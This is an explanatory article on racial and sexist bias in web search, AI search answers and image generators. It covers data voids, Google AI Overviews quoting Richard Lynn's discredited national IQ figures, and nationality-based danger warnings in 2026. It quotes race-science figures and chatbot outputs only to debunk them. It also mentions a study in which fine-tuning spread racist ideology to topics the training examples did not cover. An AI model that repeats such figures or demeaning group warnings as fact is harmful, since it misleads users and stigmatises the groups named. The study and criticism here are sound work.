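# Racist and sexist bias in AI search and image systems

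## How search and image systems produce a result, and what bias means in them

When a user types a few words, web search returns a ranked list of pages, AI search returns a written answer, image search returns existing pictures, and an image generator produces a new one. Researchers who study bias in these systems look for results that treat people differently by race, nationality or sex, and for results that repeat discredited claims about a group. Some biased results come from people deliberately manipulating a search engine, but many arise without bad intent because the systems learn from pages, pictures and clicks that reflect the prejudices of the people who made them.

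This section uses the query "CEO" as an example for all four systems. Golebiewski and boyd noted in *Data Voids* (2018) that an image search for it tended to return dozens of pictures of white men. Michael Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and danah boyd worked at Microsoft Research and the institute Data & Society.

### Ranked web search

Google's guide for site owners divides search into crawling, indexing and serving, and the first two happen before anyone types a query. Crawlers are programs that download pages and follow links from them to find new ones. They skip pages that require a login or that the owner has blocked. Google's software then analyses each page's text, title and images, groups near-duplicates, and keeps one page to represent each group in the index, a very large database. Some pages are left out of the index, often because their quality is low. When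 someone enters a query, the engine finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device.

Two signals matter especially for bias: the words that other sites use when they link to a page, and the behaviour of earlier searchers. As Golebiewski and boyd explain, when someone types "subway", the engine estimates from past data which page will most likely satisfy them, without understanding whether they want a train or a sandwich. A result's position then largely determines whether people see it. On Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led anyone to the second page of results.

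The last step is to show an excerpt of each result, usually its title and a line or two of text. The excerpt can mislead by itself. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, *Newsweek* ran a headline that named the left-wing movement Antifa as responsible, "According to Far-Right Media". Search pages cut off the attribution, so a rumour looked like a news report.

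### AI search answers

An AI search answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a query. Google calls its version AI Overviews, and Microsoft shows Copilot answers in Bing. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents for the query and the model writes an answer from them. In its advice on generative features, Google describes an extra first step called query fan-out, in which the model turns the user's question into several related queries and runs them at the same time. A question about a lawn full of weeds might produce separate searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Someone who asks what makes a good CEO would likewise get an answer drawn partly from searches they never typed. The results page shows links beside the answer.

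According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), AI Overviews use a customised version of Gemini alongside the ordinary ranking systems and contain only information that good web results support. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery tested this in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), using 55,393 trending US queries over 40 days. Of the domains that the overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. The researchers also split the answers into 98,020 individual claims and checked each against the cited pages. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and for another 7.0% the researchers found no support in the text they could retrieve. A source's quality had little to do with whether the answer reported it correctly. Retrieval and writing can therefore fail separately, since a model can misreport a good page or accurately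 summarise a bad one.

The wording of a query also affects the result. Google acknowledges that its more conversational AI Mode may answer "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" quite differently. Similarly, if a user asks why an ethnic group has some failing, the search will probably retrieve pages based on the same assumption.

### Image search and image generators

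Image search long relied on a picture's caption, page title, and alt text (a short description that site owners attach to an image) rather than on the picture itself. Golebiewski and boyd used this to explain why searches for "CEO" returned rows of white men. Most chief executives in Western countries were white men. Many people who search for "CEO" want a stock photo for a slide, and the stock agencies mainly portrayed CEOs as white men and labeled those pictures "CEO". Searchers clicked on these pictures, and the clicks moved them higher in the results. The account is plausible, but Golebiewski and boyd did not measure how much each cause contributed.

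Newer image search also uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images so that similar items lie close together. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pairs of images and captions. Training raised the cosine between a picture and its own caption and lowered it between a picture and other captions. A search engine can then embed the query "CEO" and return the nearest pictures, whether or not anyone labelled them. The results can still reflect associations in the image-caption pairs used for training. If captions with the word "CEO" mostly accompanied pictures of men, a photograph of a woman who runs a company may rank below one of a man in a suit who doesn't run one.

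An image generator makes a new picture from a written prompt. Many generators learn by removing random noise that has been added to captioned images. To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided at each step by an embedding of the prompt. The prompt "a CEO" doesn't specify sex, age or skin colour, so the model has to fill them in. Commercial products often use a language model to rewrite short prompts into longer ones, and a filter to block generated pictures that break the company's rules. In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that the company's Nano Banana generators had made more than 50 billion images.

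### Where bias can enter

These pipelines overlap enough that one list of entry points covers all of them, though not every system has all five.

1. What the web contains. If most pages and pictures about CEOs concern men, every later step starts from that. Google concedes that when most of the available information takes one view, an AI answer may reflect the imbalance.
2. What developers select for training. They filter text and captioned images by language, apparent quality or subject, and a filter can remove more material about some groups than about others.
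3. What the system retrieves. Ranking, past clicks and embeddings determine which few CEOs out of millions of pages come up.
4. What the model writes or draws. It may turn "most CEOs are men" into "a CEO is a man". If 80% of the training pictures for a job showed men and 95% of the generated ones do, that is bias amplification, an output more skewed than the data.
5. What rules the company adds. A company can block an answer, reorder results, or have the prompt rewriter ask for CEOs of different sexes and ethnicities. Such rules can correct a skew, and they can also introduce a new one.

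It is hard to tell from a system's results where the bias entered. A page of male CEOs could come from skewed web content, skewed clicks, or a skewed embedding. An audit, which systematically tests a deployed system with chosen queries and records the outputs, can show that the skew exists. To find the cause, researchers usually need access to the training data or the retrieval step, or an experiment that changes one part of the system and leaves the others alone.

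### Data voids

Search results are sometimes biased because the web contains little that matches the query. Golebiewski coined the term "data void" in May 2018 for queries that turn up few or no results. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that the name came from the missing content and "the black hole that appeared to open up". The voids that matter for bias are those where good pages are scarce and poor ones fill the results. Golebiewski and boyd's fuller report, *Data Voids* (2019), concentrates on manipulators who exploit such gaps.

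Their 2018 paper first gives an innocent example. Hardly anyone searches for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Most results are pages that weather and property sites produce automatically for every town, so anyone who wrote a few pages about the place could easily reach the top.

Searching for "black on white crime" gave much worse results, because few people outside white supremacist circles published pages with that phrase, so most of the matching pages were theirs. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in June 2015, wrote in a manifesto that he typed the phrase into Google and that the first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. His account is reasonable evidence of what the search returned, but weaker evidence that it changed his mind. After the murders, news coverage added other pages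 containing the phrase, and white nationalists moved to a new one that nobody else was using.

Search suggestions come from what other people have typed, so they can lead users into a data void. Few people begin a query with "Jews are", and many of those who do are hostile, so Bing's suggestions were hostile too until it restricted them. This can happen without an organised campaign.

Golebiewski and boyd also count "CEO" as a data void, one that reflects prejudice without anyone exploiting it. This stretches the term, because the web has always had plenty of pictures of executives, though it lacked pictures of women and non-white people labeled "CEO."

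AI answers make a data void harder for readers to notice. In a ranked list, readers can see the names of the sites, and an odd set of names is a warning. A summary presents the same material in calm, even prose. Google has made changes meant to keep AI Overviews from appearing on such searches. These help when the system can recognise the void, but it may miss one where a query has plenty of matching pages, all by one small circle of writers.

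### Kinds of harm

Researchers commonly distinguish representational harm, which affects how people are portrayed, from allocative harm, which affects what they receive, such as jobs, loans or services.

Stereotyping is a representational bias in which results tie a group to a fixed role, as when "CEO" brings up men and "nurse" brings up women. Under-representation means that a group appears less often than it should, which depends on the baseline chosen, such as equal shares or the actual workforce. A demeaning association links a group with crime, animals or insults. Repeating false claims is different because the result makes a statement that can be checked. For example, some AI answers have given "national IQ" figures taken from race science, discredited work that claims inborn differences of worth or intellect between races.

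Unequal advice is closer to allocative harm. If a chatbot or search answer suggests a lower salary request to a woman than to a man with the same record, she has received worse service, even if the answer doesn't mention women. The same applies to a recruiter's search tool that ranks some candidates below equally qualified ones because of their names.

Auditors can count representational harm because it is visible in the result itself. To show that someone lost a job or earned a lower salary because of a result, researchers have to find out what people did with it, and far fewer studies do that. Representational harm may also lead to such losses, if pictures of male CEOs affect whom people consider for the job.

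### How common AI search answers have become

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 11,372 English-language queries on Google in 2024 and 2025, using a service that simulates searches from different countries. AI Overviews appeared in 7 countries in 2024 and in 229 countries and territories in 2025. In the United States, the share of queries with an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. Because the queries stayed the same, the growth must come from Google and not from a change in how people search. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had no AI Overviews in 2025. Google has since added Turkey, but not France, to the availability list in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*.

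Two thirds of the test queries behind the 67% figure were questions, which bring up AI answers far more often than website names do, so the figure doesn't represent everyday searches. Xu and colleagues found overviews on only 13.7% of their trending queries in spring 2026, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Their overall figure implies that only about one query in thirteen was a question. Trade estimates fall in between. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reported July figures of 43% and 48% from the analytics firms Similarweb and Semrush, respectively. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) recorded Google overviews for 97% of 499 English test queries, while the Chinese engine Baidu gave AI answers to 82% of Chinese queries and 4% of English ones. How often AI answers appear in a study therefore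 depends partly on which queries it tests.

The number of users is less uncertain. Pichai said in May 2026 that AI Overviews had 2.5 billion monthly users. In a February survey, Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults said they read such summaries at least sometimes. The share was 72% among those under 30 and 38% among those 65 and over. Users cannot turn AI Overviews off, but they can filter for plain web links after each search.

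Company rules can quickly change how often people see AI answers. Aral and colleagues found AI answers on 1% of Covid queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025, and they connect the jump to President Trump's January 2025 order against government pressure on platforms. The increase is hard to dispute, but the explanation is a guess. The sample had only 74 Covid queries, and about ten months passed between the two rounds of US searches, so the data don't show which week the switch happened. Companies could likewise start or stop allowing AI answers on a topic such as race and intelligence without announcing it.

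Studies disagree about whether AI answers cite less credible sites than ordinary search results do. Aral and colleagues found that they do, and Xu and colleagues later found the opposite. The first study relied on a database of media ratings that covered only about a fifth of the domains, and it combined medium and low credibility into one class. The second used a continuous score and different queries. Neither finding shows much about bias, because both studies scored whole sites rather than what individual pages claim about a group.

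Readers who see an AI summary seldom check the ordinary results for themselves. A Pew analysis cited by Aral and colleagues found that users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found the same pattern in browsing data from March 2025, and users who saw a summary were also more likely to end their session there. In a randomised field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Randomisation avoids the problem that summaries may appear on questions that need no further reading.

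## Case reports: national IQ figures and other race science in AI answers

In 2024 Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, was investigating the revival of race science when he searched Google for the IQs of several countries. For "Pakistan IQ", he got an AI Overview with the answer 80 instead of the usual list of links. "Sierra Leone IQ" gave 45.07 and "Kenya IQ" gave 75.2. Hermansson recognised the numbers from the work he was trying to debunk, the national IQ dataset, which consists of tables of supposed average intelligence by country that the psychologist Richard Lynn began publishing in 2002. David Gilbert reported this in WIRED on 24 October 2024, and Mind Matters' *Why Google Search does not sum up the world's knowledge* quotes the passage with all three figures.

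WIRED confirmed the finding and also got answers based on Lynn's work from Microsoft's Copilot and from Perplexity, an AI search company, according to the summary in People of Color in Tech's *Google, Microsoft, Perplexity AI Search Results Promote Debunked Racist Research* (2024). For Sierra Leone, Copilot gave an average IQ of 91, about twice Google's figure. Google's Gemini chatbot gave a cautious answer to the same query.

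Google accepted that some of the answers broke its policies and removed them, but it left the web page containing the figures in place. The figures still appeared afterwards in a featured snippet, an excerpt that Google copies from a single web page and shows above the ordinary results.

Nobody disputes that these answers appeared, but the case reports don't establish how often. Hermansson already knew Lynn's tables and searched for exactly the figures they contain. A handful of searches can't show what share of users, countries or wordings would have brought up the same figures. The answers also date from October 2024, and the products have changed a good deal since.

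### What the companies said

Spokespeople for Google and Microsoft gave WIRED similar explanations. They said that very specific queries, such as those about national IQ, may have few good pages to draw on, and that the answers include links so users can look further. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of 'Race Science'* reprinted Google's statement that it wants AI Overviews to link to good pages but that the web has few of them for some searches.

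This data void explanation fits the case fairly well. Researchers who think national IQ figures are worthless don't publish rival tables of them. Russell Warne, a psychologist and chief scientist at Riot IQ, which sells IQ tests, refuses to print a ranking in *Average IQ by Country* (2026) because, he says, reliable averages do not exist. Someone who types a country's name and "IQ" will therefore mostly find pages by people who believe the figures or never checked them. When Mind Matters tried the Pakistan and Sierra Leone queries on Freespoke, a small search engine without the same AI answer, none of the links led to an academic source.

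But a shortage of good pages doesn't explain why the software gave a number, because "no reliable figure exists" was a correct answer in 2024 and critics had been publishing the reasons for more than a decade. Gemini's cautious reply suggests that Google's models could give a similar answer. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Overview summarised retrieved pages while the chatbot could draw on its training, but Google has not published a comparison that would show whether this is right.

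The point about links is even weaker, because people who see an AI summary rarely click on ordinary results, and here a click would often have led to a page with the same number.

### From a test in 1966 to an AI answer

Hope Not Hate's *What is race science?* (2024) traces Sierra Leone's national IQ figure to 119 people who took a test in 1966. Lynn entered the result in his tables as the average for the whole country. Websites that publish lists of the "lowest IQ" countries then copied the tables, and search engines indexed the lists.

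In a thread on the discussion site Tildes about the WIRED article *Google, Microsoft, and Perplexity promote debunked scientific racism in AI search results*, a user asked the search engine Kagi to summarise its top links for Sierra Leone's IQ. The summary gave both 45.07 and 91. Its four sources had titles such as "10 countries with lowest IQ in 2024" and "The top 10 African countries with the highest IQ in 2021". The summary treated a contradiction between two junk sources as a scientific disagreement, suggesting that differences in method or sample might explain the gap. A single attempt by one person is thin evidence, but it does show that both Google's number and Copilot's appeared on ordinary list pages at the time.

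By then the number appeared without the information a reader would need to judge it. The AI answer gave 45.07 as a national average. On Lynn's scale, which sets the British average at 100 with a standard deviation of 15, only about one Briton in 8,000 would score lower, assuming the usual bell curve. The two decimal places are meaningless, because even a random sample of 119 people would have a margin of error of 1.96 × 15/√119, or about 2.7 points in each direction, and this sample was far from random.

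Lynn's successors may no longer support the figure of 45.07. In *Bad Science, Good Politics*, the blogger McLaughlin examined the current spreadsheet, maintained by Lynn's former colleague David Becker, and found that the compilers raise every result below 60 to exactly 60, so an average of these results cannot be as low as 45.07. However, the operators of list sites have no reason to follow revisions, and an AI system that draws on those sites will miss the revisions too.

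The geneticist Adam Rutherford told WIRED that academia was more to blame than AI, because researchers had cited Lynn's databases hundreds of times without questioning them. That fairly explains how the databases gained their standing, but it understates the responsibility of the search companies, which chose to turn a list of pages into a single answer under their own name.

### Why researchers reject the dataset

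Lynn collected cognitive tests that others had published, converted the scores to the British scale and averaged them by country. According to Warne, the 2019 version gives "measured" IQs for 131 countries and extrapolates figures from neighbouring countries for another 72, more than a third of the total, that had no test data.

Many of the measured figures are little better. The demographer Rebecca Sear, who has repeatedly criticised the dataset, points out in *The persistence of eugenics in mainstream journals highlights major gaps in research integrity* (2023) that Angola's figure rests on 19 people and Eritrea's on children living in orphanages. In a more detailed audit, which Warne summarises, she found that the only information recorded about the 19 Angolans was that they did not have malaria. One of the Eritrean samples, 74 children from a single orphanage, is labelled "national".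 Roughly 30% of the countries depend on one sample each.

The choice of people tested is a larger problem than the small samples, which would at least produce errors in both directions. McLaughlin reports that Botswana's estimate comes from 140 adolescents in South Africa who belonged to an ethnic group that also lives in Botswana, and that Equatorial Guinea's, the lowest of all, comes from Spanish children in a home for the developmentally disabled. McLaughlin's keyword search also found 89 studies whose titles or citations mention nutrition programmes, deworming or similar treatments. The search can't show that all these samples consisted of sick children, but researchers run such studies where they expect poor health to have lowered the scores.

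Somalia's figure of 67.7 comes from tests of 2,440 children, all of whom lived in the Dadaab refugee camps in Kenya. Lynn co-wrote the study, which appeared in *Mankind Quarterly*, a journal that segregationists and eugenicists founded in 1960. Boys' raw scores rose from 13.7 at age 8 to 21.2 at age 18, but their converted IQs fell by almost 20 points. The conversion assumes that children improve as fast as British pupils do in British schools. Children with little or no schooling fall further behind that rate every year, so their converted scores make that gap look like low intelligence. After fraud cases in Minnesota's Somali community made news in late 2025, the commentator Matt Walsh posted the figure, rounded to 68, to his 3.7 million followers.

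McLaughlin's post is useful because it goes back to the spreadsheet, but some of its claims are wrong. It contrasts the spread of the Somali raw scores, 59% of their mean, with the 15% that is normal for IQ. That comparison is invalid because IQ's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are set by convention, while raw test scores have no standard ratio of spread to mean. The post also describes Haiti's widely quoted figure of 67 as the average of two studies, one of 133 rural six-year-olds who scored 96.85 and one of 54 children on food aid who scored 60. Those two scores average 78, or 86 if weighted by sample size. The 67 must come from an earlier version of the tables or from some further adjustment, which if anything makes it harder to defend.

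The most serious charge is that Lynn chose his studies selectively. He never published rules for which ones he would include. In 2010 the psychologist Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues reviewed the literature on sub-Saharan Africa and compared the studies Lynn had used with those he had left out. As McLaughlin recounts, Lynn had excluded every available study with an average IQ above 85. He rejected one sample of African children who averaged 91 because the study didn't give their ages, but kept five samples with averages from 63 to 72 that didn't give ages either.

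Using consistent rules for inclusion, Wicherts and his colleagues arrived at an average IQ of about 82 for the region, compared with 70 or below in Lynn's tables. The usual cut-off for intellectual impairment is 70. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, half of the population falls below that line when the average is 70, and about a fifth when it is 82, neither of which is a believable estimate of disability. Wicherts and his colleagues did not present 82 as the true intelligence of Africans, and said that researchers needed to study how far Western tests give misleading results when people use them elsewhere.

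Sear goes further and argues that even perfect sampling could not produce a single comparable figure, since every cognitive test assumes some cultural knowledge and puts people without formal schooling at a disadvantage. Average scores also change over time. Warne cites a meta-analysis of almost 4 million people in which scores rose by about 0.28 points a year, so results from 1966 would look about 15 points too low beside 2019 norms without a correction for the date. David Robert Grimes, who wrote the Scientific American piece, cites a rise of 26.3 points in Kenya between 1984 and 1998. He calls this a rise in "national IQ", which accepts the concept that Sear rejects, but an average that can change that much in 14 years is not a fixed trait of a people.

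### The defenders' case

The main scholarly defence of the national IQ dataset is much more limited than the list sites assume. In *National Mean IQ Estimates*, Warne (2022) assessed a dispute between researchers who used the scores to study wealth and health across countries and others who dismissed them as worthless. He documented many of the data problems and urged a "middle course" between accepting the scores without reservation and throwing out the whole dataset. Four years later he still holds that view, but he now advises readers to treat any confident list of countries as entertainment. His company sells an intelligence test, so he has a commercial interest in blaming the compilation rather than the tests. Even so, Warne is the dataset's most careful defender, and he would not endorse how Google's AI Overview used it.

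Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, offered a more popular defence of Lynn's figures in January 2025. He concedes that Lynn's method was "somewhat opportunistic" and that Lynn often extrapolated to, say, Malawians from an unrepresentative sample of a related group. But he thinks the strongest feelings about the tables come from worries about what they would imply. In McLaughlin's summary, Alexander answers that low scores need not imply anything about genes. If poor nutrition and schooling hold back test performance, he argues, people in very poor countries should score low, and someone who believes in environmental causes should expect numbers rather like Lynn's.

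Astral Codex Ten's follow-up post, *Highlights From The Comments On Lynn And IQ*, discusses what such a score would mean. People who cannot read and have little practice with symbols will do badly even on Raven's Matrices, a test of completing geometric patterns. They will probably struggle with other abstract tasks too, but the score will predict their everyday competence less well than it would for someone with schooling. This is a sensible reading of a low score, but "Sierra Leone IQ: 45.07" conveys something very different to someone who has just typed the query.

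McLaughlin replies that bad data can't support any conclusion, even a sympathetic one, and that Alexander never engages with Wicherts or Sear. The objection has merit. Poor environments should lower scores, which is a reason to expect some gap, but that doesn't show whether Lynn measured the gap correctly.

The defenders' best evidence comes from outside Lynn's tables. One commenter in the follow-up post notes that World Bank data and school results show the same pattern across countries. Another, below McLaughlin's post, writes that researchers affiliated with the World Bank linked international school tests to smaller regional ones to put 174 countries on a single scale, and that the resulting order resembles Lynn's. The ecologists Christopher Hassall and Thomas Sherratt used national IQ in a 2011 paper on statistical methods for mapping. Hassall told Retraction Watch, a site that reports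 on withdrawn research, that the analysis reached the same conclusions with scores from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, which has proper samples.

So the tables probably do contain some information about which countries' pupils do well on tests. But the scores could still be far too low, even if they correlate strongly with school results, because a correlation doesn't depend on the level or scale of the scores. For any a and any positive b, r(a + bX, Y) = r(X, Y). If every national score were stretched away from 100 so that a 75 became a 45, the correlation with school results would stay the same.

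McLaughlin reports that some of the studies in the dataset are themselves educational assessments, which may explain part of its agreement with school tests. The figures for 72 countries are extrapolated from their neighbours and add no independent evidence. School tests also measure schooling, which critics such as Hope Not Hate accept as a cause of higher IQ scores. The commenter who described the World Bank data leaves open whether ability improves school results, good schools raise ability, or wealth raises both. Averages also leave out most of the variation. Warne notes that in the 2022 PISA mathematics test, differences between school systems accounted for about 31% of the variation in performance, and for only 12% among OECD countries.

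### The campaign for retractions

If academic use gave the tables their credibility, withdrawing the papers might remove some of it. In July 2020, the European Human Behaviour and Evolution Association declared that any conclusions from the data were unsound. The first retraction that Sear prompted came in 2024. Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'* reports that *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* withdrew a 2010 paper that had used national IQ to argue that infectious disease lowers intelligence. The editors found the critiques of the dataset convincing and also considered the harm of data that seem to show whole regions as below normal intelligence. The researchers admitted some of the flaws but maintained that their conclusions stood.

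Because the journal cited harm as well as error, critics of the retraction could argue that it was punishing the paper for its topic. The paper attributed low scores to disease, not genes, but its argument depended on the size of differences between countries, which the editors no longer trusted.

In June 2024, Samorodnitsky, Bird and colleagues, including Sear, extended the call for retraction to Lynn's own papers in *Journals that published Richard Lynn's racist 'research' articles should retract them*. The seven authors describe a dinner at which contributors to a 2012 special issue of an Elsevier journal presented Lynn with a ceremonial sword for his services to "Eugenics and Psychometrics". Lynn published more than 100 papers in Elsevier journals, by the Guardian's count. In December 2024 the company said it was reviewing past papers that used the national IQ dataset.

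By November 2025 Sear had listed 174 studies based on the tables and written to 18 journals, which had led to only two retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database*. The second, on 2 November 2025, was of a 2023 paper in *Cross-Cultural Research* on the supposed electromagnetic foundations of gender inequality. Sear said most other editors ignored her or brushed her off. Elsevier's spokesperson said the company had invited prominent scientists to help establish a consensus on the dataset's flaws and that this work was "nearing completion". Wicherts told the site that Becker had fixed some methodological problems in the newer versions, but that many fundamental ones remained.

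In September 2025, Replication Index's *ChatGPT Recommends Retraction of Racist Article in the Journal "Intelligence"* (2025) asked the new editors of *Intelligence* to reconsider a 2010 paper in which Lynn and Gerhard Meisenberg argued that national IQs are valid because they correlate with skin colour. The journal, an Elsevier title, has published many of Lynn's papers. ChatGPT was given the case for and against retraction and favoured it, though a chatbot's agreement with a user is poor evidence about a paper. Still, the exchange shows that an AI system can explain what is wrong with such work when asked to evaluate it, whereas in the WIRED case another system quoted such work when asked for a country's IQ.

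Retractions will probably affect AI answers only slowly. Google's figures reached users through list sites, which don't track journal retractions. A retraction would have more effect when a system cites the papers directly.

### Other race science in AI answers

In January 2026 the New York Times reported that ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had cited race-science papers that misused data from American children. These citations undercut the companies' advice to follow the links even more than citations of list sites do. A reader may notice that a "lowest IQ" list looks shoddy, but a journal article has authors, statistics and references, and the reader can't tell from it that the researchers had no right to use the data that way.

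A model can also produce race science without retrieving anything. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) examines how this can spread an ideology to subjects the examples don't cover. One fine-tuned model, labelled Econ-Right, was asked what it thought about Asian people and replied with a passage on test performance and "group differences in behavioral traits with substantial heritability". A related model, asked what J. Philippe Rushton's theory of racial differences predicts, added that the predictions had matched what researchers observed. The paper presents these outputs as extreme, so they show what such a model can write but not how it usually behaves. They do show that cleaning up search results would not be enough, because the material is also in the models.

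An earlier example comes from medicine, where doctors long used a formula for kidney function that assumed Black people have more muscle than white people. Hope Not Hate notes that this assumption turned out to have no credible evidence behind it. In 2023 Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues at Stanford asked four chatbots nine questions about this and similar beliefs, such as the idea that Black patients have thicker skin. Every chatbot repeated some of the discredited claims. Those models are long out of date, so the result shouldn't be taken to describe current ones, but the study's method is still useful. The researchers put each question to each chatbot five times, and the same chatbot sometimes gave the false claim in one run and left it out in the next, so a single screenshot could have made it look better or worse than it was.

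## Case reports: results that demeaned a group or changed with the group named

In August 2026, a Reddit user noticed that Google's AI Overviews changed sharply with the group named after "I'm alone with a". Tangermann and Christian (2026) confirmed this for the technology site Futurism on 20 August, in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone*. The answer to "I'm alone with an African" began with steps for anyone in danger: lock the door, move somewhere safe, call 911. After a note that being alone with another person is a concern only if you feel threatened, it listed more safety steps, including leaving the area. "I'm alone with an Indian" brought up similar advice. Neither query included any mention of fear. Futurism also got a warning for "Pakistani", while the advice about a Brit was to offer tea and remark on the weather, according to the summary in Shopifreaks'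 *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026).

Answers also changed with the religion named. Bhaskar Mitra, a researcher in Montréal who studies information retrieval, saw an Instagram post about the query "am alone with a muslim" and got the same hostile answer when he tried it. Mitra (2026) reports in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* that replacing "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu" did not produce it, though other users had posted similar answers about other religions and identities. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* describes two screenshots. In one, the Muslim query led to advice about leaving the area or calling 911 if the user felt unsafe, along with a reminder to show the person "standard human respect". In the other, the answer about an Israeli called the person "an individual, just like anyone else".

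The French version began with a video that the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted on 23 August. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026) quotes both searches. The answer to "Je suis seule avec un italien" suggested enjoying Italian charm, but trusting one's intuition if one didn't feel safe. It may have mentioned safety because "seule" is feminine and identifies the speaker as a woman. With "algérien" instead, the answer implied more danger, giving the numbers for the police and for emergency text messages by its second sentence.

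Most of the other reported results showed the same pattern. Hajdari, in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, contrasts advice to talk with a Norwegian with advice to call the police about a Somali. The German broadcaster DW got warnings about Indian, Colombian and South African men, according to Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026). HuffPost found an exception when it tried "I am alone with a Haitian" and was told that nationality made no difference. Haiti is poor, mostly Black and often in the news for gang violence, so if the answers simply followed stereotypes, HuffPost should have got a warning. Google may already have had a rule for Haitians, or HuffPost may have got a mild answer by chance.

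### Google's explanation and the fix

Google replied on X on 20 August that such results "aren't what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It added that results vary a lot from search to search and that the warnings "aren't unique to any one group". The company also told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag.

That explains why emergency numbers appeared, but the query about the Brit also included "alone". Unless the difference was chance, the name of the group must have affected either whether the flag took effect or what the model wrote afterwards. Google hasn't published how the flag works, but one guess is that a classifier adds up signs of danger and acts above a threshold. "Alone" would bring every query close to the threshold, and "Algerian" would push it over while "Italian" would not.

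A month earlier, Common Sense Media, an American group that assesses media for children, had criticized Google for the opposite failing. It found that Google's AI search features missed or mishandled signs of suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and psychosis. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) quotes Google's reply that the test used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries". At any given level of accuracy, a filter that catches more real emergencies will also raise more false alarms. Nothing published indicates that Google made its filter more sensitive after the July criticism, but the August cases show that false alarms can affect some groups much more than others.

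Google seems to have fixed the problem in stages. According to Shopifreaks, nationality queries returned neutral answers after Futurism contacted Google, but a query about someone from Virginia Beach still brought up the warning. This supports Google's account of the flag, since people from Virginia Beach are rarely a target of prejudice. It also suggests that engineers had dealt with the nationality words but left the flag in place. The French answers were still circulating on 23 August, three days after Google's statement. By 26 August, the prompts HuffPost had tried before were returning generic replies or requests for more context.

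The later answer for "Muslim" described being alone with a Muslim as "completely normal, safe" and mentioned the controversy. By then the system could draw on news articles about the query, so a search repeated in September was not the same test as Futurism's. Coverage of the Charleston murders had similarly added new pages to the data void around "black on white crime".

Life.ru's Russian report *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) suggests that some groups were still affected in October. It describes searches for "я наедине с…" ("I'm alone with…"). The answer about a Belarusian mentioned friendliness and humour, and the one about a Ukrainian recommended neutral topics of conversation. The answer about an Avar, a member of a mostly Muslim people from Dagestan in southern Russia, advised going to a crowded place or seeking help. Users had noticed in late September that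 the answer about Uzbeks had changed from warnings to remarks about hospitality and traditions. Life.ru receives money from the Russian government and doesn't give the number of searches, so this is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if Google was correcting groups and languages one at a time.

### Chance or pattern

Screenshots of AI answers can be faked. When users mocked AI Overviews in May 2024, a Google spokesperson said some of the examples were "doctored or that we couldn't reproduce", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Google tweaking AI Overview after Obama Muslim blunder* (2024). This objection doesn't apply to the August 2026 cases, because several newsrooms reproduced the answers and Google accepted them as real.

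Chance is harder to rule out. Mitra thinks the results almost certainly differ by location, time or user, and that Google may also be sampling, which means picking among several likely answers instead of always giving the most likely one. Researchers for Common Sense Media's *Google’s AI Search is failing kids* asked one history question repeatedly and got materially different answers 43% of the time. Small changes to a question can also change the answer. In 2024, Google responded to "how many Muslim presidents has the US had?" with the false answer that Barack Obama was one. Journalists got the correct answer when they left off the question mark, according to The National's *Google takes down incorrect AI answer* (2024).

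If half of all "alone" answers contained a warning, whatever the group, someone who searched once for each of two groups would get a warning for only the first in ½ × ½ = 25% of attempts. If many people tried this and posted only those pairs, the screenshots would look like strong evidence of prejudice even though warnings were equally likely for both groups.

But chance would produce the reverse pair equally often, with the police for the Italian and charm for the Algerian, and none of these testers reported one. The testers weren't fully independent, since later ones knew which groups had already drawn warnings. Even so, the warnings went in the same direction in English and French and for several groups, so chance probably explains some individual screenshots but not the pattern.

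It is not known how often ordinary users saw such answers. No tester published a count of warnings out of a fixed number of searches, and few people type "I'm alone with a Somali" into a search engine unless they have read about it. Checks after the fix have the same weakness. If a warning still appeared in one search out of five, three searches would miss it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

### The same prompts without a results page

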